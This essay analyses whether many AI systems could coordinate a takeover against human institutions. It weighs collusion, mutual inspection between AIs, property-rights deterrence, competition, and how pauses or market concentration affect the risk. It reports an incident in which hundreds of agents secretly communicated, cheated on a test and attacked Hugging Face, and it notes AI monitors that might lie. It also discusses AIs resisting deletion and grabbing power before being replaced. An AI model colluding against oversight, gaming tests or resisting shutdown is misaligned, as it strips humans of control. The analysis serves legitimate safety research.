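Courts and retaliation both need someone strong enough to act against the wrongdoer. A court relies on police to carry out its orders, and a victim who can't fight back alone needs allies. As AI systems take on work in police forces, armies and companies, people may come to depend on some AIs to restrain others. A coordinated takeover would remove that protection, because the AIs that should have stopped the attack would join it or stand aside. Many AIs could then act together against human institutions, even though none of them could seize control alone.

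AIs could take over together without being exceptionally intelligent. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines one scenario with up to hundreds of millions of AIs of about human ability. People can't oversee them all, and the AIs conspire and gather resources at sites safe from human interference.

Courts could struggle to deal with harm caused by AIs well before that point. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, points out that a court must first establish which AI caused the harm, which is difficult when AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. Making the owner pay avoids this problem, but only while owners control their AIs and courts still function.

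### Why AIs might stick together

Copies of one model start out with the same weights, so they probably have much the same aims. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares count all the copies that work towards one end as a single AI. But copies can still be rivals if each one aims for its own survival or the success of its own task.

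AIs with different aims might still find ways to trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AIs could inspect each other's minds for signs of dishonesty, or redesign themselves so that others could check them easily. The AIs could also build a successor together that pursued a mixture of their goals. Humans couldn't safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a fair design from one that would cheat them.

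Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, doubts that these methods would work so well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI that opened its mind to inspection might prove little. One of the builders could hide a back door in the joint successor. Even rational parties can fail to reach a deal when each hides its true strength, or when neither can commit to keeping its promises. Better interpretability would weaken Assadi's first point, because tools that help people check an AI could also help AIs check each other.

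A conspiracy also has to stay secret while it grows, and any member could expose it for a reward. Suppose a plot needs 100 AIs that decide independently, and each has a 2 per cent chance of informing. The chance that none informs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the 100 are copies of only five models, and copies always decide alike, the chance rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a plot among near-copies seems much more plausible than one among unrelated AIs.

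### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

The attack doesn't show that rival AIs would cooperate. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, and most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company. They were mainly trying to cheat on a test, which is very different from trying to take power. Their cooperation was also imperfect and sometimes broke down into conflict.

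OpenAI's training may have encouraged the agents to work together. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agreed scope of the investigation did not cover whether this training explained the agents' behaviour, or whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The incident is therefore good evidence that near-copies with a common interest can act together on a large scale, but weak evidence about whether AIs with different makers and aims could do the same.

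### Would AIs have reasons to keep the law?

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Robin Hanson argues that competition would restrain AIs as it restrains people and organisations. An army has to consider the other armies that might oppose it, and an employer can't exploit workers who can easily leave. If many suppliers offer AIs of similar ability, a dangerous AI will face rival AIs, and humans will have AI advisers. Hanson finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system to escape these checks.

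He had earlier argued that a shared law matters more than shared values. *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) compares a future among much more capable AIs to retiring abroad. A retiree needs neighbours who respect property, whatever else they believe. Humans could likewise live on their investments, provided the AIs applied the same law to humans as to each other. Most of the later argument is about whether AIs would do this.

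Barnett, who opposed an indefinite pause in the 2023 debate, wants to give AIs a lawful way to pursue their goals. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If the law let it earn money, it could buy them, whereas stealing them might get it switched off.

A reader objected that AIs would look for ways around the law wherever legislators drew the line. The reader gave the example of an AI that could expect to double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would have 1.2 times its present wealth on average. Barnett replied that good laws would give the vast majority of AIs no strong reason to harm humans. That may not prevent a crime that one AI can commit alone, but a coordinated takeover needs many participants, so Barnett's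 reply is more convincing for a takeover.

### The fear of being next

Assadi offers a reason for AIs to respect human property even if humans no longer do any useful work, whereas the trade that Salib and Goldstein describe depends on AIs wanting something from people. His example is Alaska, where all private property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it. He thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner would then fear being next, and people would stop working and investing.

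In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi applies this to a world with several grades of AI. The weakest AIs would see the strongest rob humans for being useless, and would know that newer models might one day make them useless too, so they would want the law to protect owners who no longer work. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI companies, so he has a commercial interest in a future with many capable AIs.

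As historical evidence, he cites the Bolsheviks' confiscation of factories and land after 1917, when industrial output fell by about 80 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the new government was taking property from people whose work the economy needed. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that AIs could remove unproductive humans without losing any production. Filan also suggested that an AI might be easier to upgrade than a person. If so, AIs might not expect to become obsolete, and would have less to fear from the precedent.

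Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could keep order among themselves while excluding humans. They argue that an AI could rob humans and still be trusted by other AIs, just as a man can take his hen's eggs without his neighbours calling him a thief, because they don't think hens have property rights. They also compare humans governing powerful AIs to mice who legally own most of a city and make all its big decisions. Few people would expect the mice to stay in charge, even if nobody could predict when they would be overthrown.

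A simple calculation shows when Assadi's deterrent would work. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs could take it without a costly fight and divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If the precedent adds a chance *q* that the AI later loses everything, the robbery pays on average when

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *h*) > 1,

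that is, when *q* is less than *h*. If humans own 10 per cent of everything, a 10 per cent risk of being next is enough to deter each AI. Alternatively, if the robbery destroyed a tenth of all wealth, there would be nothing to gain. But if humans own 90 per cent, each AI could become ten times richer and should accept any risk below 90 per cent. The deterrent is therefore weakest when AIs have just become strong enough to rob humans, who still own almost everything. It gets stronger as AIs accumulate property of their own, if the law allows them to.

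There are historical examples on both sides. Assadi notes that Amazon doesn't rob people who sell ice cream on the beach, although it is far better organised, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule. He accepts that dispossessing the Tasmanians in the 19th century may have been rational for the settlers. European powers that often fought one another also met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming African territory, without inviting African rulers. Yudkowsky and Soares predict something similar for AIs. Assadi replies that rational expropriation has often involved groups that didn't share a legal system, which is why he wants to bring AIs into the human one early.

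### More copies, arriving at once

By Assadi's reasoning, the danger is greatest when a powerful, sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. If various AIs develop gradually and join organisations that also include people, he expects them to depend on existing property law. A pause could make the meeting more sudden by creating an overhang, which could let developers run many copies of a new system at once, before society had experience with a few.

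Some steps in this argument have more support than others. The chips used to train a model could run the copies, and the July attack shows that near-copies can act together. But AI Impacts found little evidence that other technologies jumped ahead after pauses, and the claim that so many copies could defeat everyone else, including older AIs, is conjecture.

Assadi's argument fails if one AI becomes far more capable than all the others, because it would then have no rivals to fear. He gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. Whether one happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Improvement accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Based on the historical evidence, he thinks the odds that *r* is above 1 are about even. He lowers his estimate for an explosion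 because past researchers also got more chips and data every year, which AIs in a rapid explosion would not. After a pause, though, the AIs might start with a large stock of unused chips, so his estimate would probably have to be somewhat higher.

A pause might also help by giving existing AIs more time to become part of the economy. If they could own property, they would have a reason to defend the law against newer AIs. They cannot currently own property, so a pause would have this benefit only if governments also gave them that right.

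### Fewer kinds of AI

Restrictions could also leave fewer developers, for instance by protecting today's leaders from newcomers, and there would then probably be fewer kinds of AI. How this affects the danger depends on how many kinds a takeover requires. The table is based on the assumptions that each kind independently has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to take over, and that an attempt always succeeds if enough kinds want it.

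| Kinds of AI | Risk if any one kind can succeed alone | Risk if more than half must join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% |

Having more kinds of AI protects people if a takeover needs broad support among them, but increases the risk if a single kind can win alone. A restriction that cut the number of kinds from nine to three would raise the risk fivefold in the first case (last column) and lower it by almost half in the second (middle column). A coordinated takeover by definition needs many AIs, so having fewer kinds would make that danger worse, unless the few remaining developers became much easier to inspect.

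Variety probably helps less than the table suggests. Developers use similar training data and methods, and some train their models on the outputs of others, so their AIs may share faults. Nine companies' AIs might have only two or three distinct sets of faults. Johnson's review of Europe's privacy law is some evidence that regulation can concentrate a market. The claims that concentration would make AIs more similar, and that similar AIs would be more likely to seize power, are conjecture that goes beyond what the July attack shows.

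Variety also matters when AIs monitor other AIs. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. With fewer developers, it would be harder to find a capable monitor unrelated to the AI under suspicion.

### A shared grievance

AIs from different developers might unite because the law treats them all alike. Assadi worries that if humans deny rights to every AI, "AIs against humans" will become the obvious way to divide the world. He compares this to slave revolts, which have sometimes ended in indiscriminate massacres, as in Haiti in 1804. The comparison is speculative, since enslaved people had human feelings about their treatment and AIs may not. But as Salib and Goldstein argue, an AI that cares only about its goals can still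 have reason to resist deletion.

Confining capable AIs could add a lot to such a grievance, though a halt on training would add little. This could be a problem for a late pause such as Plan A's, because the AIs doing alignment research in locked data centres would all be in the same position and would have five years to plan. On the other hand, an AI that wants power during a race has to act before a newer model replaces it, even if its chances are poor. If a pause removed that deadline, the AI could wait, and people would have longer to discover what it wants. Both effects are conjecture, and nobody can say which would be larger.

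### Time to build defences

Delay most clearly lowers the risk by giving people time to detect AIs acting together and make it harder for them to do so. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), OpenAI has disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, about two months before the attack. OpenAI made repairs during its later pauses, which is direct evidence that developers can use a pause to improve their defences. The repairs don't show that the defences would hold against much stronger AIs, or against AIs that had learned to hide their cooperation.

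If a ban held, nobody would build stronger AIs, so they couldn't take over. Existing AIs would remain, including any that can already act together as OpenAI's agents did, so they would still need monitoring.

A ban that almost everyone obeys could increase the danger in one respect. Hanson's checks depend on many competing AIs of similar ability. If a single secret project broke the ban, its AIs would face no rivals of similar ability, and the rest of the world would have only older systems to defend itself with. The project would probably have few chips, so it could run few copies of its AIs at first. The danger would depend largely on whether inspectors found the project before its AIs could spread to other computers.
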